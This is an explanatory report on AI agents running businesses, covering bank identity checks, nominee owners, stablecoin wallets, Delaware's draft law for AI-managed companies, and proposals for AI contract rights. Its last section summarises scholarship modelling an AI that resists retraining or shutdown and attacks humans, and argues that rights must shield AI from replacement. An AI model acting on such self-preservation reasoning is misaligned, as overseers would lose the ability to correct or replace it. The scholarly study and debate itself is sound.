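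This would probably break the founder's or the company's other obligations. The IRS would expect the name of a new responsible party, but there would be none. Bank contracts also ask for updates. For example, the account terms of Increase (2026), a banking-technology company, require business customers to report changes in beneficial ownership, and let the bank ask the customer's governing body for a resolution identifying who may act for the customer. A program could produce a document called a resolution, but a compliance officer would presumably want to know who had adopted it. A bank that found out could close the account and send the company a cheque for the balance, which the company would have nowhere to deposit.

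### The rules in 2026

Aineko LLC might once have had to reveal its owners to the federal government as well. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, including Ohio LLCs. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state still have to report. BlockEden.xyz lists the act among Manfred's legal problems without mentioning the exemption.

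The exemption makes the bank's check more important. Few states ask who owns an LLC, so for many American companies the name on the tax form and the name in the bank's file are now the only official or semi-official records of a human in charge.

In February 2026, FinCEN also relaxed the bank's check slightly by allowing banks to identify a company's beneficial owners when the company first becomes a customer, instead of every time it opens another account. The bank must check again if it has reason to doubt the information it received or if its own risk procedures require it. Increase's *Bank Account Agreement*, updated in July 2026, still makes business accounts subject to the identification requirement. But a founder who opens one account and then disappears is now less likely to trigger a second check.

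No American regulator appears to have issued guidance on AI agents as bank customers. Guidance would be useful even if an agent can't be a customer, because banks still have to decide what an agent may do with a customer's account. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two speakers at an industry conference in June warned that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

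Banks differ in how much access they give agents. Four of the largest American banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes some smaller banks that are more welcoming. Ant International, a payments company, has introduced a business account that agents can use within permissions set in advance, though the account is for merchants rather than for the agents themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

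### What a name on file is worth

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules exist mainly to stop money laundering and other financial crime. They help investigators trace money to a human, but they do not make that human liable for the company's debts.

Suppose the memberless LLC hires a retired accountant as its manager, and the bank records her as the person in control. If the agent then leaves the LLC owing $200,000 for printers with only $5,000 to its name, the accountant owes the seller nothing under the contract because, like McDonald in the Domino's case, she is not a party to it. She might be liable if she had guaranteed the debt, lied to the seller or taken the company's money, but the bank's record does not make her liable.

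The seller probably won't see her name before shipping. The bank's records are confidential, so a supplier cannot simply ask the bank who controls a customer. The seller could get the information in a lawsuit, but the printers may be gone by then.

The account still helps the seller in some ways. A seller who wins a judgment can ask a court to order the bank to hand over the LLC's balance, and the bank will comply whatever the program does. The accountant can also testify. *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* asks whose deposition a lawyer would take when a company run by an agent breaks a contract. The accountant is a good first choice, because the company has told its bank that the accountant is in control.

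The bank can also stop payments when it sees signs of fraud, money laundering or sanctions violations. An order for too many printers from a legitimate seller shows none of these, and the bank has no duty to ask whether the company needs the printers.

KYC gives the developer almost no incentive to build a more careful agent, because the developer's name doesn't appear in the bank's file unless it also owns or runs the company.

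### Borrowed names

A founder who does not want to appear in the file can pay a nominee, someone who lends their name to a company that another person or a program really controls. The IRS does not accept nominees as responsible parties, and knowingly giving a bank a false beneficial owner can be a crime. But while the bank has to verify the named person's identity, it can generally rely on the customer's word that this person really owns or controls the company. A nominee with a genuine passport therefore passes the check unless the bank knows of something that casts doubt on the customer's claim.

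A listing on ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, comes close to selling this arrangement as a product. It offers a Wyoming LLC with a tax number and an insured bank account. A human "sponsor" is the legal owner and passes a one-time identity check, and the operating agreement gives authority to the agent. ClawHub has flagged the listing for suspicious patterns. If the sponsor really keeps the profits and watches what the agent does, this is an ordinary one-member LLC. If the sponsor has promised to do neither, it looks a lot like a nominee arrangement, but the identity check would give the same result.

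The United States already has many companies whose real owners are hard to find. ICIJ's *The gatekeepers who help open America to oligarchs and scammers* describes an agent in Wyoming who represents more than 250 companies from a camper north of Cheyenne, and another whose clients came through a firm that advertised "full anonymity" in Polish. Such agents receive legal papers for companies they need not own or control. States can act against a fraudulent company afterwards, but dissolving it does not refund its customers. Colorado's attorney general has brought actions to dissolve several fraudulent companies and had websites connected to 11 businesses taken down, according to his office's *Weiser launches crackdown on fraudulent Colorado businesses*.

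A nominee is also a risk to the founder, who would have to trust someone willing to lie to a bank. The bank will take instructions from the humans authorised on the account, so a nominee with signing power can empty it or cut off the agent.

### Stablecoins and wallets without a bank

It is easier for an agent to avoid banks altogether and use a stablecoin, a crypto token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Anyone can hold stablecoins in a wallet, which is essentially a secret key, and a program can create one in a fraction of a second without showing identification. Coinbase launched wallets for agents in February 2026, and Rentier Digital describes them as a way to operate outside the banking system. Wenbin Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain*, a Cambridge analysis, that the people who wrote the rules for cryptocurrency did not expect software to transact with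 no human involved.

Payment systems for AI agents already exist. x402 is an open protocol that lets software pay instantly without a human, and Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe are setting up a foundation to govern it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026). The article on ClawBank's logo contract reports that x402 handled 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in one thirty-day period in May. The average was about 32 cents, so agents seem to be using it for small purchases, perhaps of data or computing time, and not yet for bulk orders of office equipment.

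A memberless LLC could still buy printers with stablecoins if it found a willing seller. The seller's bank or exchange would identify the seller when the seller converted the tokens to dollars, but it might not identify the buyer. A seller who receives $20,000 in stablecoins before shipping 100 printers faces little risk. The LLC's own customers face more. A customer who sends it $300 in stablecoins for a printer that never arrives can't dispute the charge with a card company, and may have nobody to sue except the LLC, whose address is a registered agent's office.

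The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet, and do so at the request of the authorities. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law that takes effect by January 2027, will require licensed issuers to be able to carry out lawful freezing orders and to run their own identity checks. Issuers generally check only the people who buy tokens from them or cash them in, so these checks will not identify everyone who holds a token in between. But the law could help a creditor of a memberless company. If the creditor can show that a wallet belongs to the company, a court may be able to order the issuer to freeze the tokens in it, even if only the program has the key.

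If the company has a landlord, employees or a tax bill, it will also eventually need an ordinary bank, or an exchange that converts tokens into dollars. Exchanges in the United States have to identify their customers too. Manfred was supposed to use both, trading cryptocurrencies and moving the proceeds to a bank account. A program that only buys computing power from other programs could avoid both for much longer.

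### Know your agent

KYC identifies the people behind an account but not the software using it, so several companies and scholars want to identify agents as well. The industry calls this "know your agent". In a typical version, an agent carries a signed digital credential that records who deployed it, which company it acts for and what it may spend. Stephanie Cohen of Cloudflare, whose talk Nijkerk's newsletter summarises, wants websites to be able to check which bot is visiting and why, and then admit, block or charge it.

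This would help the printer seller before the sale, when KYC helps least. A credential could show the buyer's spending limit, as a signed mandate already can, but it could also show that the buyer is an LLC with no human manager, in which case the seller could ask for cash.

It is hard to say what the credential identifies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent may already be many instances running on several models. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's action to some human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a distinct, lasting unit. Thin identity is enough for most contract disputes. The article on the logo contract includes the question of whether upgrading an agent's model between negotiation and performance changes the counterparty. It does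 not if an LLC made the contract, just as General Motors remains bound after it replaces its purchasing manager. Thick identity matters more for reputation, because a seller who trusts an agent for its last 500 orders wants to know whether the same software is placing the next one.

A credential, like a signed mandate, can't show whether a criminal has taken control of the agent. An honest, fully identified agent can also still order 1,000 printers by mistake. Owners who don't want to be found have no reason to give their agents credentials unless enough sellers require them. Perplexity's refusal to label its shopping assistant on Amazon suggests that even well-known companies may expect identifying their agents mostly to get them blocked.

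*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry with three levels, meant to give owners a reason to sign up. At the lowest level, an agent gets a unique identifier. At the next, its registration describes it in more detail and brings legal protections in return. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee set aside to pay claims, and an agreed way of settling disputes. Werbach expects the resulting information to let insurers price the risks, so the system could continue without a government mandate.

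The bond would help the seller most, because it backs the agent with money as well as a name. If the printer LLC had posted $50,000, the seller could recover up to $55,000 instead of $5,000, assuming no other creditor claimed the money first. That is still far short of $200,000. A larger bond would cover more, but it would leave an honest company with less to spend on printers. Delaware's draft law combines disclosure duties with financial requirements of its own.

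## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses have their legal home in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. A draft bill there would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a new kind of company whose manager must be an AI agent. Unlike Bayern's memberless LLC, an AIC would always have an owner, and it would need a minimum bank balance.

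### From resolution to draft

In July 2025 Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution that gave Delaware's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). The law would set up a "sandbox", a programme in which companies test new technology under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that an AI agent probably could not start a Delaware LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's policies, and asked whether it should be able to. Government Technology quotes her as saying that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer" at that point.

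The drafting took longer than planned, and the 36-page bill for the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban had posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

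Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the public case for the bill on July 14 in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on companies run by AI and is chief executive of Norm Ai, which develops AI for legal and compliance work.

On October 26 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and on industry's involvement. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

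Nobody had introduced the bill by November 19, when Quinn said it was still a draft and linked to the June text. No later draft appears to be public. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, expects the General Assembly to take it up in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

### One owner and an AI manager

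Under the draft bill, an AIC has exactly one member, who picks an AI agent as its manager. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days. If the AIC loses its member, it dissolves. The operating agreement cannot override that rule, so Bayern's method of removing the owner from an LLC would not work here. One AIC also cannot be the member of another.

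The AIC, not its software, would be the party to a contract. But unlike the Restatement, the draft allows the software to be a legal agent. It provides that the manager "is an agent of the AIC", and its definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. An AIC therefore could not escape a contract by arguing that software cannot be a legal agent.

This status comes with few rights. The operating agreement binds the AI agent, but only the AIC and its member can enforce it. Only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, though the bill's supporters have said otherwise. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits as well as defend them, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Under the June text, if a customer had not paid for 100 printers, the agent would have to ask the member to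 sue.

The AIC's public filing names the member and describes the company's purpose, and the company has power to act only within that purpose. The draft treats outsiders as knowing what the filing contains. A seller who shipped 1,000 printers to an AIC set up for online tutoring might therefore have trouble enforcing the order, though the draft does not specify whether such a contract would be void.

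In March 2026, Arbel and colleagues proposed a similar company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. They expect AIs that control a company's resources to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so that over time each company would behave like a single lasting actor that responds to the threat of liability. Delaware's draft doesn't depend on this, because the member can retrain or replace the agent. The operating agreement must include an accurate summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member doesn't have to file it with the state, so a supplier may not learn that the software has changed.

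### What an AIC knows and intends

In *Quoine*, the judges had to work out what a programmer had been thinking. The draft avoids that inquiry with two presumptions:

- **Knowledge:** The AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training.
- **Intent:** The agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

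Suppose the printer seller is an AIC, and its agent logs that an order for 1,000 printers is probably a mistake before confirming it. Under the *Quoine* majority's rule, a log entry that no human read might not count as the seller's knowledge. Under the draft, a court would presume that the AIC knew, which would greatly help a buyer pleading mistake.

The words "can derive" extend the presumption much further. A capable model could work out that a firm with 90 employees does not need 1,000 printers, so the AIC might be presumed to know this even if the model never considered it. On a literal reading, an AIC would be presumed to know a huge number of new facts whenever it upgraded its model. A court would probably limit the presumption to facts that the agent had some reason to work out.

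If the AIC is the buyer, a court would presume that it intended to order 1,000 printers because its agent did so. The draft does not specify how to rebut this presumption. The AIC could offer the member's instruction to buy 100 and a log that shows where the agent went wrong.

Such a log should exist, because the manager must document every action in a signed record, though an electronic signature is enough. The member must keep the test records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox. The Innovation Attorney claims in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that a contract would bind an AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. The June text contains no such condition. It would be a bad rule for sellers, who cannot see the buyer's compliance system before they ship.

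A missing log would not by itself make the member liable for the AIC's debts either, because the draft rules out liability based solely on a failure to "observe formalities". The main reason to keep good records would be that the officials running the sandbox can ask for them at any time.

### The capital test

An AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it meets five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
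- It has enough capital for the business it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets are greater than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
- Its cash and easily sold short-term securities at least equal that minimum.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The member would have to put in enough cash to pass the test at the start. After that, the AIC couldn't pay money out to the member if the payment would make it fail the test.

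Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AIC that resells office equipment has $60,000 in cash and no debts. It meets the minimum and could pay its member almost $10,000. The agent should order 100 printers at $200 each but orders 1,000 on credit.

Once the printers arrive, the AIC may still meet the asset requirement if its accounts value them at cost. It would then have $260,000 in assets, more than the $200,000 debt plus the $50,000 minimum. If the printers would resell for only $120 each, its assets are $180,000 and it is $70,000 short. It would also fail the third condition if it could not raise the other $140,000 before the bill was due.

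Even the correct order, 100 printers for $20,000, would have reduced the AIC's cash to $40,000, below the minimum, unless it had resold $10,000 worth of the printers before paying. The company can therefore spend only about $10,000 of its $60,000 at a time. This limit protects its creditors but is expensive for a small business.

### The liability shield

Section 81-303 gives the members of an AIC the same liability shield that members of an ordinary LLC have. It also protects a member from liability based solely on the claim that the AIC was the member's legal agent or "instrumentality", the Restatement's word for a program in relation to its user. This added protection applies only if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act in dispute.

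Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member is liable in two situations. The first is using the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", a term that also covers conduct the person should have known was of a prohibited kind. The second is causing or allowing the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention only the first. A member also remains responsible for its own conduct, such as carelessness in setting up the agent, but a negligence claim would be as hard for the printer seller to win here as against the founder of a memberless LLC.

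Neither exception seems to cover the printer order. The AIC's purpose was to resell office equipment, and nobody committed fraud. It is less clear whether the AIC was adequately capitalised "at the time" of the order, because it had enough capital just before the order, but the order itself may have left it with too little. Even if it was undercapitalised, the seller would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's instrumentality or agent to hold the member liable.

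### Can the seller reach the member anyway?

The seller may have a much simpler route. Under section 81-402, the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the AIC for those contributions and lets a creditor enforce the obligation on the AIC's behalf.

Suppose the agent has resold the printers and wasted the proceeds, so the AIC has only its original $60,000 and owes $200,000. If the member had no duty to add capital, the seller would get at most $60,000, or 30 percent of what it is owed. To pass the test again, the AIC would need assets of more than $250,000, so the member would have to add just over $190,000. The AIC could then pay the seller in full and still have its $50,000 minimum.

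On this reading, the seller cannot make the member pay for the printers but can make the member give the AIC enough money to pay for them. For contract debts, the shield would give the member very little protection, and an ordinary LLC would have been a better choice.

The member would have some good replies. Section 81-303 excludes liability for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", if it arises only because someone is the member. A court could read this as ruling out the claim. The member could also dissolve the AIC on learning of the order and argue that it no longer had to keep the company capitalised.

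The seller would answer that its claim rests on a specific duty to fund the company, which arose before the dissolution. Letting creditors enforce that duty would achieve little if the general shield cancelled it whenever the AIC had debts. A court might compromise and make the member top up only the minimum amount, but the draft's test counts all of the AIC's debts.

The seller's reading fits the text somewhat better, but the draft has not been enacted and no court has interpreted it. That reading is also hard to reconcile with the drafter's aims, since Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the shield was the incentive for companies to join. The indemnity section adds a further problem. It requires an AIC to reimburse its member for many costs of being sued as a member, and the exceptions do not mention capital contributions. Read literally, the section might require the AIC to return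 the $190,000. A court would surely avoid that result, but the General Assembly could more easily prevent the dispute by stating whether the duty has a limit.

Even if the seller is right, the member may not have enough money to pay. The general rules on AICs allow a human to be the member, but the sandbox accepts only entities formed in Delaware and defines "entity" to exclude individuals. During the sandbox trial, the member would therefore normally be a company with its own liability shield. That company must prove when it applies that it is adequately capitalised, but the draft does not expressly require it to stay that way. If the member is an LLC with $50,000, the seller can normally recover at most $110,000 from the two companies.

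### How the trial would work

A founder could not register an AIC unless a committee with ten voting members approved the test. The members would be the Secretary of State, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers and two people with AI experience chosen by the governor, and two people chosen by the Secretary of State. The committee would normally decide within 30 days of receiving an application, but it could take another 30.

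Applicants would have to describe the risks, explain how they would wind the test down, and swear that they can terminate their AI agent. They could also ask for exemptions from Delaware's laws, regulations and licensing rules. Criminal and consumer-protection laws would still apply in full, and a state agency could veto any exemption from the rules it administers. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that developed the proposal, could not predict which exemptions companies would want, and said the state would find out when they applied.

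An AIC can have any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said he did not think a company would do this in practice. Federal licensing would be a larger obstacle, because Delaware cannot waive it.

Each test could last up to 24 months and the whole programme 30 months. The act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the General Assembly extended it. Some creditors have three years to sue after a dissolved AIC publishes a notice, so their claims could outlast the act. The draft does not explain what would happen to those claims.

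Before dealing with the printer seller, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, its registration number, the existence of the liability shield and the date the test ends. It would also have to say that Delaware does not endorse it, where to complain, and that any dispute must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. It would not have to disclose how much money it has, so the seller would not learn from these disclosures that the company ordering $200,000 of printers has only $60,000. The committee can require further disclosures, and the company's funds would be an obvious one to add. The draft also doesn't require a human to read the notice, so the seller's own AI agent might receive it and accept the order a second later.

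An AIC in the sandbox could deal only with other entities, not with individuals. It could not have sold a plane ticket to Moffatt, or two printers to the woman who wanted them for her home office. This limit is sensible for a first trial, but it fits poorly with one of Callahan's main arguments. He told his committee that the lack of a clearly accountable party was a problem for "ordinary Delawareans" as well as for businesses. An AIC's activities might still injure ordinary Delawareans during the trial, but they could not be its customers, so legislators would have little evidence from the trial about consumers when deciding whether to make AICs permanent.

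### Suspension and dissolution

The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, would run the sandbox day to day. If this administrator had reasonable grounds to believe that the member was breaking the law, going beyond the approved purpose or acting against "public policy", the administrator could immediately suspend the test and order the AIC dissolved. If an AIC's agent ordered another 1,000 printers every morning and the member did not add capital, the administrator would have grounds to act within days. No official could do the same to an ordinary LLC that ordered too many printers.

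The member could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. The draft rules out any further appeal, including review under Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act. Rejected applicants could not appeal at all. A court might still hear a constitutional challenge, but that case could reach Delaware's Supreme Court, whose chief justice has a seat on the committee.

As a creditor, the seller could also petition the Court of Chancery without the administrator. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general can ask the court to dissolve an AIC that lacks adequate capital, has gone 30 days without an AI agent, or is acting unlawfully or outside its purpose. The court can order a different remedy instead. The threat of dissolution may help the seller more than dissolution itself, because it gives the member a reason to put in more money. If the AIC is insolvent, Delaware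 collects its $1,000 annual tax before the seller gets anything.

### Is a visible defendant enough?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that banning companies run by AI is unlikely to work, and that giving them a legal form creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. If the United States does not offer that legal form, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Callahan points out that AI agents are already doing business, citing Morgan Stanley's decision to give them access to stock-trading platforms.

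The printer seller would prefer an AIC to a memberless LLC with $5,000 because an AIC has a named owner, more money and an official who can shut it down. An AIC must also have a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, so someone working from a camper could not serve as its agent.

But most people who want an AI agent to run a business can form an ordinary LLC and let the agent run it, as Meow's customers already can, rather than choose between an AIC and an anonymous offshore system. The draft would not stop them, so they could avoid the capital requirement and the disclosures without leaving Delaware. The sandbox would mainly attract companies that want an exemption or the extra protection in section 81-303, and perhaps some that want to look respectable, so it would reveal less about the operators most likely to leave their suppliers unpaid.

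Critics disagree about whether the shield is too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton questions on the Business Law Prof Blog whether an AIC would protect its owner. The duty to add capital is a strong reason to share that doubt. Jenkins wonders why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to TechSpot, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed excessively generous and that nobody had justified it well enough.

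Zeberkiewicz answers that the shield is like that of any LLC. This answers Jenkins fairly well, because the owner of an ordinary LLC already has such a shield even if an AI agent makes all the decisions. It answers Baker less well, because no statute guarantees owners of ordinary LLCs that adequate capital will defeat the argument that the company was merely their instrument.

The supporters also answer that an AIC must have capital in exchange for its liability shield. The strength of this answer depends on the minimum amount, which nobody has published. A minimum of $50,000 would be ample for a company that buys 100 printers at a time, but trivial for one that trades shares or flies delivery drones.

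Comer worries that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions. The exceptions for fraud and lawbreaking address part of this concern, but they do little when the member behaved properly and the agent did something harmful that nobody expected. The best reply to Comer in those cases is the duty to add capital, if it works as the seller would like. However, supporters can't easily give that reply while also telling companies that the liability shield is the reason to join.

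### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Comer's office announced his inquiry under a headline, reproduced by Targeted News Service, about "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Quinn also raises the question of transparency, because under the draft many records that companies give to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act.

Complaints would also be secret. The administrator could pass a complaint against an AIC to other agencies, but this would not make it public, and the member could not reveal it to the public unless a law required it. If three suppliers had already complained that an AIC had not paid for its printers, a fourth supplier could not find this out from the state.

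The certificate of formation is public, and the committee may publish interim reports. It must also publish a final report within six months of the last test, but that would be too late for anyone who traded with an AIC during the trial. Companies may be unwilling to give regulators details of their AI systems without a promise of confidentiality. That is a good reason to keep the technical details secret, but it hardly justifies hiding unpaid bills.

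Norm Ai's role has drawn criticism too. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the plan's co-authors are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez openly described the work on AICs as a public-private partnership "led by Norm Ai". The draft does not mention Norm Ai or require anyone to buy compliance software. But the Secretary of State could later issue rules on how AICs must keep their records, and a company that helped develop the system would be well placed to sell them the tools to comply. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for committee members, although they may be subject to Delaware's general ethics laws.

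The state also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to those revenues. LoPucki expected this kind of motive to push states towards weak regulation. The direct revenue would be small at first, since even 10,000 AICs would pay only $10 million in annual tax. Delaware probably has more to gain from remaining the default home for American companies if many of them come to be run by AI.

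Patibanda-Sanchez defends the draft law by saying that the state would be testing AICs before adopting them permanently, not "just trying it out for the first time". A trial is better than immediate adoption, but the committee that approves the companies would also write the final report on how the trial went. Its chair has already said that she wants AICs to move from the sandbox into Delaware's permanent law if they prove beneficial.

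## Proposals to give AI systems contract rights, and laws that forbid it

Under Delaware's draft law, the company would be the party to every contract, and the AI agent would only manage the company. Some scholars have asked whether the AI itself could be the party.

Lawrence Solum, a law professor, asked in a 1992 article whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and Solum suggested insurance. In 1996, Tom Allen and Robin Widdison considered legal personality for computers in the article that UETA's drafters later quoted. They thought it would be hard to identify the legal person. It might be the hardware, the software or both, and different people might maintain the parts in different places.

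In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year. They argued that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that companies can be legal persons only because humans represent and direct them. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

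The Law Commission of England and Wales returned to the question in its 2025 paper. It made no recommendation and doubted that current systems were advanced enough, but thought the option was worth discussing because AI is progressing rapidly. A legislature would have to decide which systems qualify and where those systems would get the money to pay claims.

### A game between humans and AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed argument for contract rights. Salib and Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They think this would make such systems less likely to destroy or disempower humanity. Their argument depends only on how AI behaves, not on whether it is conscious.

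Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system has goals of its own, the developer loses money whenever the system pursues them, and so has good reason to retrain it or switch it off. An AI that foresees this has reason to stop the developer, along with anyone who would take the developer's side. Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI as two players who can each attack or ignore the other:

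| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AI** | 3,000 points each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| **Humans attack AI** | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 points each |

If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 points by attacking and 3,000 by doing nothing. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are only illustrative.

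Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. A treaty between humans and the AI would not help either, because the winner of a war could ignore it and the loser might not survive to sue.

Salib and Goldstein also consider a law against deleting AI systems or changing their goals. In their example, the law moves 1,500 points from humans to an AI that works for them obediently. The AI then prefers to obey, because fighting would get it only 1,000. But the law would fail if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, because humans could not give the AI the 1,000 points it needs without falling below the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also be tempted to repeal a law that only made them worse off, and the AI would know this.

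### How trade is supposed to help

A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose an AI offers a vaccine formula in return for computing time. Each side would like to take what the other offers and give nothing back, but if a court will make a defaulter pay, both do better by keeping the bargain. Salib and Goldstein give each side 3 points for a completed trade and 5,000 for a successful attack. An attack ends all trade, but the two sides can otherwise trade many times, and after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001 points.

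The AI would also need property rights, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. And it would need the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged it, because otherwise people could threaten it to get better terms.

Even if AI systems had all these rights, either side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but hope that granting the rights would signal that humans intend to trade.

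Salib and Goldstein's model ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and a surprise attack is worth more. This may not defeat their argument, because they imagine billions of small trades, and the discount between one and the next could be tiny. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has little reason to care about next year's trade, so the rights would also have to protect it from being replaced.

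They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI systems, which can copy themselves.

The essay *Beyond Control* sets out the strategic case for AI rights. One objection in its online discussion is that humans could let AI systems grow rich and then confiscate their wealth by law. Salib and Goldstein answer a similar worry about taxes. They point out that foreign companies and many immigrants cannot vote, but governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because this would destroy the gains from trade. This answer works only while future trade is worth more to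 humans than the wealth they could seize.

### What the argument assumes about AI

The argument applies to an AI that has goals conflicting with those of humans, can plan around what humans will do, and is roughly as capable as a human. Humans can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could defeat them with little risk. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak, so their argument gives no reason to let the printer agent own a bank account.

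Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI will eventually do every valuable job better than people, but they think the two could still trade. They compare the AI to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would give up $500 in billings to do it, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work.

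Humans need energy to live, however, so an AI that was short of energy would, they write, have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". The whole case for contract rights could therefore depend on which resource runs short first.

They would withhold some rights. An AI could not copy itself without oversight, and it would have no right to improve its own abilities or to broad privacy. They take no firm position on voting rights.

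### The case against AI rights

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute think that almost any rights for AI would be a mistake. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they distinguish natural personhood, which humans have, from juristic personhood, which companies have. The idea of juristic personhood dates back to at least 1250, when Pope Innocent IV explained how a monastery could have rights although it had no soul.

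Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time, which current AI systems are unlikely to have. They object to juristic personhood on grounds of control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, writes that rights exist to provide freedom from control. An AI with a few rights could argue for more, and people would sympathise with it more easily than with a company. If AI systems got the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

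The objection about votes does not apply to Salib and Goldstein's basic package, which includes neither votes nor free copying. The slippery-slope objection is stronger, because an AI with property could spend it on political influence.

Salib and Goldstein reply to the worry that wealth would make AI more dangerous. In their view, the danger depends on whether war would leave the AI better off than trade, not on whether the AI could win. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each of them more than that. Salib and Goldstein would also let an AI keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more able to harm humans.

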